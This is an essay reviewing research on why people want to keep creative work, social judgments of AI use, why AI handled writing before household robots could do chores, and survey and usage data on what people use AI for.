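People can also value something because they worked on it, even if the work was no fun. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) tested this with a plain black storage box, which left no room for creativity or personal taste. Of 52 people at an American university, some assembled the box from instructions and the others received an identical one already assembled. Everyone then bid for their box. Anyone who bid at least a randomly drawn price bought the box at that price, so people did best by bidding what it was worth to them.

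The builders bid an average of $0.78 and the others $0.48. With so few people, the difference was barely statistically significant, but further experiments produced similar results. In one, people who had folded an origami frog or crane bid $0.23 for it, while other people bid only $0.05. The makers valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued origami by experts ($0.27). Another 14 students expected others to bid about as much for their cranes as they did themselves, so makers apparently overestimate how good their work is.

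In a third experiment, 118 people in pairs each bid on their own Lego set and their partner's. Those who had built their set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's. The two bids did not differ significantly among people who had received a finished set, which suggests that ownership alone does not explain the higher bids. They also did not differ significantly among people who had built their set and then taken it apart.

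The dismantled Lego example may apply to housework. The effort of washing dishes is undone by the evening, whereas a drawing can hang on the wall for years. People may therefore lose less by handing over the dishes than the drawing, even if both tasks take an hour.

Psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, also weakens when AI does the writing. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to produce four postcards to a friend from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI versions, and used the fourth as the AI wrote it. They then rated whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

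People felt much less ownership of all three AI postcards than of the one they had written. They felt more in control when they could edit the AI's text, but they did not feel significantly more ownership than when they simply accepted it. A study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate difference, and people who felt more in control did tend to feel more ownership. Still, the result suggests that light editing does little to make a text feel like one's own. But professionals who edit AI drafts may change far more than 30 words of a short postcard.

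The participants also posted the cards on a website and filled in the author's name. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI, although most felt that the text belonged to it. Seventeen thought that disclosure should not be mandatory, and one explained, "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered". In a second study, 96 people received ready-made postcards supposedly written by an AI or by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. They were more inclined to treat the text as the ghostwriter's when they believed the ghostwriter was human.

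### Identity

Some activities help people define who they are, so a keen baker may turn down a bread machine that a busy parent would welcome. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni studied this in six experiments and surveys in *Man Versus Machine* (2018). The table shows the three studies in which people chose whether to have an automated feature.

| Automated feature | Identity less prominent | Identity more prominent |
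|---|---|---|
| Free motor to assist pedalling, Dutch students | 78% accepted after writing about flowers | 66% accepted after writing about cycling |
| Fishing rod that sets the hook by itself | 61% chose it | 45% chose it when told to imagine that fishing was part of who they were |
| Free motor to assist pedalling, imagined keen cyclists | 80% accepted for commuting | 57% accepted for weekend rides |

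The cyclists in the last row all imagined being equally keen, and only the purpose of the bike changed. So the same person may want a machine for one ride and refuse it for another, just as someone may want help cooking pasta on a weekday but not a Sunday roast.

People's reactions also depend on how much of the work the machine takes over. Leung and colleagues asked about 400 Americans whether they would borrow equipment from a neighbour to make bread, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely). For a machine that bakes the whole loaf, those told to imagine being keen amateur bakers averaged 0.12, compared with 1.52 for everyone else. For a machine that only kneads the dough, the averages were 1.08 and 1.25, a difference too small to be significant.

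In another experiment, 402 business students read one of three advertisements for cooking equipment. One described a machine that completed the whole process at the touch of a button, and the more strongly students identified as cooks, the less they liked it. Another described the same kind of machine as letting cooks use their own recipes and set the time, temperature and speed. Students who identified strongly as cooks liked that one about as much as other students did. This may be one reason cooking came last among household activities that people wanted a robot to do.

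Leung and colleagues argue that keen bakers and anglers want to be able to credit the result to their own skill. In the fishing experiment, people expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, so doubts about its performance did not put them off. The wish to take credit helped explain the choice of rod. Enjoyment narrowly missed statistical significance, although its estimated effect was slightly larger (−0.32 compared with −0.30). The experiment is therefore good evidence that credit matters, but it gives little reason to rule out enjoyment.

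Most of these studies also asked people to imagine a situation, such as being proud of their baking, and participants could guess how they were supposed to feel about a bread machine. One survey avoided this problem by asking 150 American drivers what car they owned. For each additional point on a seven-point scale of how strongly drivers identified with driving, the odds of owning a manual car were about 1.3 times as high. This held after the researchers accounted for drivers' skill with a manual gearbox and their opinion of how well each type performs.

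### What colleagues and clients think

The five-cent bids for other people's origami show that a maker's pride doesn't give anyone else a reason to care. Other people's objections to AI therefore need a separate explanation. The workplace is a useful place to test explanations because much of the work there isn't expressive.

Jessica Reif, a doctoral student at Duke University, told the news site PsyPost that employees at several organizations had hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, not because of its output. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested in four experiments with 4,439 people whether this worry was justified. Their poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), summarizes three of the results:

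- Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source.
- People did judge employees who used AI more harshly on all three counts, compared with employees who had other help or none.
- In a hiring task that rewarded good choices, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

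Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* found that people judged AI users more harshly than employees who asked a colleague or used other software, so getting help is not the problem by itself. The hiring result suggests this penalty may shrink as more of the people doing the hiring use AI.

The fear of being judged also changes how people work. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. A good report from an evaluator could earn them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and sorted the images less accurately. They did this to avoid looking dependent on a machine, even though the task involved little creativity.

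Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, found that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI, even when the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. A reviewer could think less of the engineer and still be happy to use the code. With a personal letter, it is much harder to separate an opinion of the writer from an opinion of the letter.

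People can think less of a text just because they suspect AI helped write it. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), people rated freelancers' writing lower for quality, content and structure when they thought AI had helped. They also suspected freelancers with East Asian names more often than White Americans, so someone who wrote every word can be marked down too. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) cites evidence that such suspicion harms novices more than established professionals. It also notes that people hide their AI use more when a task is sensitive or reflects on them personally.

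### "Dear Sydney"

During the 2024 Paris Olympics, Google ran a television advertisement called "Dear Sydney" for its chatbot Gemini. In it, a father asks Gemini to help his young daughter write a fan letter to the American hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Many viewers objected, and Google withdrew the advertisement.

The girl might have lost something by not writing the letter herself. She could have enjoyed writing it and would have learned from it, and if she was like the people with the AI postcards, she would have felt that Gemini's version wasn't really hers. But most of a fan letter's value is to the recipient. An Olympic champion already knows that she is inspiring, but she may well be touched that a child sat down and tried to tell her so, even with spelling mistakes.

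*Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports five experiments on how 3,649 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks such as writing wedding vows, speeches and personal messages. Everett explains in a University of Kent article that others see people who use AI for these tasks as making less effort and caring less. Participants were far less critical of using AI to write code or organize a schedule.

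Readers give similar reasons in their own words. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 929 comments from people who had learned that AI was involved in a text. Some felt cut off from the author's emotions, while others disliked a mechanical style or doubted that the author had checked the facts. In 82 comments, readers called AI inappropriate for certain kinds of communication, especially emotional ones. The more of the text AI had written, the worse people's opinions became.

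However, some people take AI help as a sign of affection. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants thought it showed that the other person was making an effort, though a few considered it insincere, and one called it "a perfunctory act". One woman who discovered that her mother had asked AI how to communicate with her said, "It felt really warm—I almost wanted to cry right then." All the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which probably made them more forgiving.

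The mother put in extra effort, since she consulted the AI and then still had to talk to her daughter. A parent who has Gemini draft the letter saves effort, or at least appears to. The advertisement would probably have annoyed fewer people if the father had asked what a fan letter usually contains and then let his daughter write it herself.

Parents have always helped small children with letters, sometimes by supplying most of the words, and Google's defenders could point to this. But a parent who does so spends time with the child, and the recipient can value the trouble both of them took. Reif and colleagues found that people judge AI help more harshly than a colleague's help, which suggests that many would see a difference here too, although the finding concerns workplaces rather than families.

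### Poor quality or automation itself

Some viewers may have disliked the advertisement only because they expected a bland letter. To separate a text's quality from its source, researchers can show everyone the same words and change only the label. *Me vs. the machine?* did this with advice written by ChatGPT. Some participants learned that ChatGPT had written it, while others believed it came from another online worker. Those who knew the true source rated the advice less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

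The words were identical, so the advice itself can't explain the difference. But people may still have been thinking about quality, since someone who can't tell whether advice is sound may reasonably use its source as a clue. The lower rating for authenticity is harder to explain this way.

Friis and Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two objections by asking people to imagine that AI had become better than humans. Their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations (quoted in Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Each person rated ten occupations twice, first judging AI "given current capabilities", then imagining that it could outperform humans in the job's core tasks at a much lower cost (wording from Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026, *Morally Repugnant AI?*).

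With AI as it was at the time, a majority supported full automation for 30.0% of occupations, or about 280. With better and cheaper AI, the share rose to 58.3%, or nearly 550. For the additional occupations, which include many desk and counter jobs, people objected mainly to AI's performance or price.

To find the jobs that people would protect regardless, Friis and Riley asked respondents to rate seven statements about an occupation on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that they would feel betrayed if they discovered AI doing the job. Friis and Riley averaged the ratings and called automation of an occupation morally repugnant only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met this test, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

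Artists, athletes and funeral directors also fall in this group, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE). Better technology alone was not enough to win people's support for automating bakers either, though the article does not list them among its examples of repugnant cases. The public therefore agrees with Maciejewska about artists, but would let AI take over most other jobs if it did them well enough.

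Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so the boundary of the protected group is uncertain. An occupation averaging slightly above 4 would probably count as ambivalent, even if it would have counted as repugnant in a larger survey. Riley also points out that the survey did not ask people about their own occupations, and that people may be less relaxed about automation when it happens.

It is also unclear what people imagined when the survey told them to suppose that AI outperforms artists. A machine can outperform a payroll clerk by making fewer mistakes, but if part of a painting's value comes from who painted it, a machine could paint more skilfully than an artist and still not do the artist's whole job. Some respondents who refused AI may therefore have doubted that it could outperform artists, rather than objecting to AI that did.

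Support for AI that assists people was much higher, at 94% of respondents for current AI and almost 96% for the advanced version, according to SUFE. But people don't accept every kind of help. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which uses of AI they would accept. One marketer would use it to extend an existing promotional image but not to create a whole show poster, because that would take away "the integrity of art itself". *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) similarly contrasts tools that help artists develop concepts, which people welcome, with systems that copy a particular artist's style without permission.

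MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for the decision to be personalized. An AI that predicts share prices can meet both conditions. Gemini may well write better than a small child, but a child's fan letter doesn't meet the second condition because it is supposed to be personal.

### When nobody knows who made it

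Many people can't tell whether a person or a machine made something. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, with 696 people, those who were told nothing about the source rated the AI poems higher on average than the human ones. Telling people that AI had written a poem lowered their ratings of it.

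Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Regular readers of poetry might judge differently, but ChatGPT at the time was also much weaker than today's models. Since people liked the AI poems, it is hard to argue that they object to AI poetry because they can tell it is bad.

A blind test doesn't show that the objection is mere prejudice, because it measures only what people think of the words or the picture. That is all many readers care about in a product description or a set of instructions, but a fan letter also tells the recipient something about the sender, and a blind test removes that information. If McLaughlin-Levrone couldn't tell Gemini's letter from the girl's own, that would show only that she could mistakenly believe a child had written it.

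How much readers care who wrote something depends on the work and on the reader. Someone who picks up a thriller for the plot may lose nothing if a machine wrote it, while someone who reads a memoir of grief wants to know that the author lived through it. One reader may be disappointed to learn that ChatGPT wrote a poem while another is still happy with it, and neither is wrong about the poem's quality.

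## Why AI could write and draw before robots could do housework

AI wrote passable poems before any robot could put away the laundry. This order depended mainly on supply, because companies sell what they can build at a price someone will pay. The preferences of poets, readers and clients don't explain it.

### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made the same observation in the 1980s, and researchers now call it Moravec's paradox.

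Moravec explained this difference by evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for a very long time, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old, which would explain why people find it slow and tiring. If he is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

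People also struggle to describe skills they use without thinking. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "We can know more than we can tell". The rules of chess fit on a page, but someone who finds the shoulder seams of a T-shirt by feel could hardly write instructions exact enough for a robot to do the same.

Language models have a similar gap in their abilities. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！*, a Chinese report on a test in a robot simulator, describes a model that recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. In the test, the language models beat a specialized robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but did worse at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed at controlling a robot's joints directly, but did better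 when supervising a controller already trained to move it.

Evolution only partly explains which skills are hard to automate. Recognizing a face is also an ancient skill, yet many phones use it to unlock. Engineers trained face recognition on huge collections of photographs, which suggests that the number of examples matters at least as much as the age of the skill.

### Data, copies, mistakes and homes

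Language models learned from text that people had already written, so nobody had to write billions of sentences specially to train them. Image generators learned from pictures that people had already posted. Many of the people who made this work object to its use. Robots have no comparable record of hands at work to learn from, because a video of someone folding a towel shows where the fingers go but not how hard they grip.

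Robot companies have to produce much of their own training data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. Each step towards handling new objects or places seems to need about ten times as much data, which can turn days of collection into months.

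Chatbots are also easier to copy than robots. Once a company has trained a chatbot, it can offer it to another million people without building a machine for each of them, though it still pays for the computing. Each household robot needs its own motors, hands, cameras and battery, and someone has to repair it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, puts the price of 1X's humanoid Neo at $20,000 and that of Figure 03 at $130,000, which is more than six times the price Figure AI was aiming for.

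Most mistakes also do less harm on a screen, although a wrong figure on a tax return is an exception. One of BookBub's authors found AI's suggestions rarely usable but still liked having them, because a bad suggestion takes a second to delete. A robot can also work by trial and error if it is making a picture. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had the language model GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and got an impressive result after five iterations. Trial and error is less acceptable when a robot is putting away a wine glass, because a failed attempt could break it. A humanoid can also fall on someone, and Holson points out that the sudden movements it makes to stay upright are dangerous too.

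Finally, every home is different and keeps changing. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves around their robots, and Rivière and Denain report that robots there pick up and move items with over 99% reliability. At home, people buy new pans and duvets and leave chairs in the way. Holson warns that even a robot that impresses in a demonstration might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

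### Putting away one load of laundry

Suppose that 20 clean, dry items lie in a heap in a basket, and a robot has to fold them and put them away.

1. **Walk to the basket.** Robots are best at this step, because being 10 centimetres off rarely matters when crossing a room. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), every language model tested walked a simulated humanoid to its goal in every navigation trial.

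2. **Pull out one item and spread it flat.** Many robots fail here, because cloth has no fixed shape and one sleeve may be underneath another garment. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF with a real two-armed robot. Models had failed in all 143 valid attempts to spread out a T-shirt before GPT-6.2 Astra managed it in November 2026.

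3. **Fold it.** The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success with T-shirts and shorts, but 75% with harder items such as jeans, according to Rivière and Denain. Its robot could fold a shirt only if someone had already buttoned it. A T-shirt that was inside out took about 20 times as long as it would take a person.

4. **Pair the socks and sort the clothes by owner.** A robot from Sunday Robotics has rolled up matching socks. Sorting is partly a matter of knowledge, and no amount of dexterity will tell a robot which of two teenagers owns the black hoodie.

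5. **Carry the piles to the bedroom and put them away.** Physical Intelligence's robot has tidied bedrooms in homes it had not trained in, but it often needed more than one try. Putting folded clothes into a full drawer is harder, because the robot has to make room without unfolding them.

Small failure rates add up over a load of laundry. If a robot folds each item correctly 95% of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it folds all 20 items in a load correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, it would misfold one item per load. Many owners would happily refold one T-shirt to avoid folding 20, as long as they didn't have to check the whole pile to find it.

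Robots do much better when every item is the same. DYNA Robotics' system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. At that rate, it would fold a batch of 20 without a failure about 89% of the time. It also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. A later version folds about 40 shirts an hour, so a load of 20 would take half an hour. That is slow, but Rivière and Denain point out that speed matters less at home, where the owner can do something else meanwhile.

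### Household robots in late 2026

People can already buy or hire a humanoid robot for housework, but a person may be steering it. In August 2026, Tau Robotics began a pilot, open to 1,000 homes, of a remotely steered robot housekeeper that costs $30 an hour in San Francisco. It vacuums, wipes counters and takes out the trash, according to Maule's Live Science article *Have your say*. De La Cruz reports that one customer thought it did a solid job.

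That customer no longer had to do the chore, but it was not strictly automated. Someone else was still doing the cleaning by controlling a robot remotely. This could be a useful step towards automation, since companies also use remote operation to collect training data. It also means that a stranger may be able to see into the home.

Neo costs around $20,000, or $500 a month, and can fold shirts and answer the door. The Chinese firm UniX AI has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a robot on wheels that makes beds, cleans toilets and fries eggs. Maule notes that companies usually film promotional videos in tidy, controlled settings, and that some robots sold as autonomous still rely on a person for the difficult parts.

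Tests give a better idea of what robots can do by themselves. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice rounds and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

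GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scenes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra had a perfect score for playing a melody on a toy piano and for adding numbers on an abacus. But the models did badly at dishes and laundry, the two chores Maciejewska named. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

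The models in this test were general-purpose and had very little practice, so the results understate what a specialized robot can do. By February 2026, Figure's robot had loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, but it handled only larger items, not forks or knives.

A specialized model did far better in a factory. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. In Mercedes-Benz car plants, a humanoid running it picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in order, with 96% success. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), this was a proof of concept, and Google DeepMind did not publish the number of trials or how long the task took. Metal brackets also keep their shape, and a factory can put the bins in the same place every day.

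Progress has been fast since September. In XDOF's tests on 16 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, covers five sets of tests. In August 2025, the best system could do 17% of the tasks reliably, meaning at least four times out of five. A year later the figure was 25%, and by November 2026 it was 43%.

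On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts, since the figures imply about three minutes and $12 per attempt. Playground estimates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The first estimate is based on only three months of progress.

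Holson had expected useful home robots to be at least 15 years away. Before this latest jump, he shortened that estimate to at least six years. A successful demonstration can come long before a reliable product. He recalls that Waymo's self-driving cars were on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

### Which office tasks AI reached first

The difficulty of handling objects explains why AI could do office work before housework, but not which office tasks it could do first. Ranjit and colleagues studied this by comparing how workers experience tasks that are more and less exposed to AI. A task is exposed if current or near-term AI could do it or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone wants that.

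The study measured exposure with the AI Impact Index, which links AI patents to descriptions of work tasks, and counted tasks above the 75th percentile as exposed. A patent shows that someone thought an invention was worth protecting, but not that the invention works well or that any worker uses it.

Workers had rated only 171 tasks, so Ranjit and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extend the ratings to 10,131. They had GPT-4o answer the same questions, in the role of a worker in each occupation, about what a task involves and how it feels. They mainly compared 3,179 exposed computer tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, adjusting for sector and occupation.

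The differences are small, although the researchers report that gaps within particular sectors are often larger. They counted a difference if it was statistically significant and at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and seven of the 33 questions met this standard. Exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, and lower on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. The lower scores fit Moravec's paradox rather well, since reading other people is also a very old skill.

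When the team repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences held up. The exception was creativity, the difference most relevant to Maciejewska's complaint. The 171 tasks may have been too few to detect a real difference, or GPT-4o may have overrated the creativity of exposed tasks. For example, "formulating basic layout design" may sound more inventive than it feels to an art director who does it routinely.

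GPT-4o's ratings differed from the workers' by 1.10 points on average, only slightly more than the workers' ratings differed from each other. Averaging over thousands of tasks removes random errors of that size, but not a consistent tendency to rate some kinds of work too high. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater increased agreement, but almost three quarters of the increase remained when the team shuffled its ratings at random among the tasks.

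The study therefore provides stronger evidence that AI is reaching tasks people enjoy than that it is reaching creative ones. Its main comparison covers only tasks done on a computer, so it can't show whether AI generally reached enjoyable tasks before drudgery.

### Did companies choose the wrong direction?

Maciejewska's post said that the push for AI was going in the wrong direction, which implies that companies could have gone another way. That is mostly unconvincing for laundry and dishes. Robot cleaners and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market, although each does only one narrow job. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would have a large market even at around $20,000. They may be too optimistic about the price, since most consumers in Altman Solon's survey would not pay nearly that much, but any company that could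 have built such a robot still had good reason to do so.

Research on text and images also turned out to help with housework robots. Holson used to doubt that language models would help robots much, because planning the steps for making tea is easy compared with picking up the teapot. But many robot models now build on models trained on text and images, so they don't have to learn from scratch what a teapot is. Companies might well have made slower progress on housework if they had skipped writing and drawing to concentrate on it.

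Critics have a stronger case about what researchers chose to work on. Brooks complained that early AI research defined intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. This left out things a small child can do, such as finding the way from the bedroom to the living room. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, arguing that Moravec's paradox only describes which problems the AI community finds worth working on and cannot predict which ones are hard.

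The recent jump in robot skill gives some support to the view that part of the earlier delay came from a lack of effort. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding ability would predict, and Playground believes this is because their developers have begun training them specifically for it. But Playground can't confirm this explanation from public results, and the same training might have achieved little with the weaker models of 2023.

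Profit also gave companies a reason to automate paid work. An employer who automates copywriting saves wages, while a household that automates its laundry saves unpaid time. A company seeking profit will therefore tend to favour copywriting, even if people would gain more from a laundry robot. Feasibility and profit explain what companies chose to build, but this explanation doesn't answer someone who objects to letting profit decide.

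Feasibility is a much weaker excuse for automating creative work before chores when both can be done on a computer, as with illustrating a children's book and filling in a tax return. Developers could not easily have built a language model that reads tax rules but can't write a story, because it learns both abilities from text. They could still choose which uses to develop into products and advertise, and the study of start-up companies suggests that founders pay little attention to what workers want. Ranjit and colleagues add that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to give to AI, often before the people who do those tasks have any say.

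## What people use AI and household machines for

Few people have a say in which machines companies build, but outside work they can usually choose which ones to use. Those choices help test whether people want what they tell pollsters they want.

### What Claude users wished for

The largest collection of wishes comes from people who already use AI. During one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and fears for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Claude asked a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. It asked people what AI would do for them if they "could wave a magic wand", then put each person's answer into a single main category.

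| Main wish | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on more valuable work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | Personal growth, health and emotional support | 13.7% |
| Life management | Schedules, organization and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | Less work and fewer chores, more family, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | Income and economic security | 9.7% |
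| Societal transformation | Problems such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | Starting and growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | Knowledge and new skills | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | Help with making art, games, music, films or books | 5.6% |

Life management and time freedom, which together make up almost a quarter of the answers, come closest to Maciejewska's wish to be rid of drudgery. People in the largest category also wanted AI to take over their routine work, but they hoped to spend the time on better work.

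The 5.6% for creative expression covers people whose main wish was for AI to help them make something, such as a French software engineer who spent three years on a game and had to make it less ambitious. Someone who wanted AI to do the paperwork so that they could paint without AI would probably be counted under time freedom instead.

The categories also depend on how far Claude pressed people. Many first talked about productivity and mentioned their families or free time only when Claude asked what they hoped to gain from it. One office worker in Colombia said AI had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

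Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards their wish, and 81% said yes. Anthropic put the other 18.9% in a category called "AI hasn't delivered". One of them, from Germany, wanted AI to clean the windows and empty the dishwasher, leaving time for painting and poetry, but found it was "exactly the other way around". The category also includes people who found AI inaccurate, so the 18.9% figure doesn't measure how many people had the German respondent's complaint.

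Only 11.7% of people in the study worried that AI would take away meaning or creativity, compared with 26.7% who worried that it was unreliable, although people could name several concerns. This is weak evidence about the general public, because everyone in the study had a Claude account and agreed to talk to Claude. Writers who refuse AI on principle are unlikely to be among them. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), some artists and writers who took part found AI too rigid to help with their work. They may avoid it as much because it works poorly for them as because they want to keep the work.

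Anthropic (2026) later asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy with AI would look like in ten years, and published the answers in the June report of its *Economic Index*, a series on how people use Claude. Over half hoped for outcomes such as meaningful work done with AI or careers that still matter, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so at least some people wanted both. However, only 12% of respondents were women, so the survey provides little information about the people who do most of the housework.

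### Writing, pictures and songs

In January 2026 the research organization NORC asked 1,144 American adults how often they used AI for twelve tasks. Fuqua and Townsend report the results in *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, written for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Forty-four percent had used AI at least once to revise something they had written, 40% to write a paragraph or more, 36% to generate an image and 31% to brainstorm a creative idea. Only 16% had used it to create a poem or song.

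Most people rarely write poems, with or without AI, but almost everyone has to write a paragraph now and then, so this order doesn't necessarily show a preference for keeping expressive work. The survey doesn't show what share of people who write poems get AI to do it. Regular use is also less common than these figures suggest, since only 15% had AI write text at least once a week.

The figure for images is high for something many people think of as art, but someone who can't draw gives up no pleasure in drawing when a machine makes a picture for a party invitation. In the formula for delegating, p and a are both close to zero for that person, and the picture is nearly free.

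Usage records show that much of the writing people use AI for is routine. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is the main study of ChatGPT use and covers the period up to July 2025. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two thirds of writing requests were to change existing text, according to HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. Writing's share of work-related use has hardly changed since. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts it at 39.6% of work-related conversations in Signals, the usage data OpenAI now publishes regularly.

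Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, divides all messages, at work and elsewhere, more finely. Editing or critiquing text accounted for 10.6%, personal writing for 8%, translation for 4.5% and fiction for 1.4%. Personal writing can include both expressive writing, such as a condolence letter, and practical writing, such as a complaint to a landlord. Even if all of it were expressive, personal writing and fiction together would make up only 9.4% of messages.

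*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found a much higher share of fiction requests in WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who let researchers record them in return for free access to a chatbot. A language model labelled 34% of the 573,453 English conversations studied as requests for fiction. Its labels seem reliable, since the researchers agreed with 97% of its fiction labels in a sample of 300 conversations. Part of the difference from 1.4% arises because that figure is a share of messages, not conversations. But WildChat's users also didn't need an account, and people who want a free and anonymous chatbot may well want more stories than the average ChatGPT user.

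In Anthropic's June report, more than 80% of the conversations that produced creative writing were for personal use, with a lot of poetry, fan fiction and invented worlds. About 13% were for work, usually video scripts, screenplays or speeches, but for blog posts and articles the work share was 81%.

Many people who generate poems and stories in their free time may be acting as readers, which is how *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes them. Their use of AI may therefore be consistent with wanting to keep creative work. A fan who asks for a new story about a favourite character may be doing so instead of reading a book, rather than instead of writing. Usage records can't be used to distinguish this fan from a writer who has AI write a draft.

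Pictures have become more common on ChatGPT as the tools have improved. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) calls multimedia, which includes analysing and finding media as well as making it, the fastest-growing use. It made up 7.8% of messages after the release of a new image generator in April 2026, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The overall rise is small, since Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* had already put multimedia at 7% in 2025.

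By contrast, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials made up a falling share of work use on consumer accounts as more specialized tasks grew, though it was still the leading work use. These figures leave out accounts that companies provide for their staff, so they don't cover much of the routine writing that people do for an employer.

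### The occupations that most want automation

People do not seem to use AI mainly for the work they want to be rid of. Shao and colleagues compared their WORKBank survey with records of Claude use from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers had the highest average desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use.

Shao and colleagues suggest that early adopters and certain jobs dominate the records of AI use, so use may lag behind what workers need. Programming is the clearest example. Computer and mathematical occupations account for about 4% of American jobs, but their tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026).

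The 1.26% may exaggerate the mismatch, because it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those ten occupations. If they make up 1% of American workers, they use Claude about as much as everyone else. Anthropic also can't see what job a user has. It matches conversations to occupations by content, so a payroll clerk who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula could be counted as a programmer.

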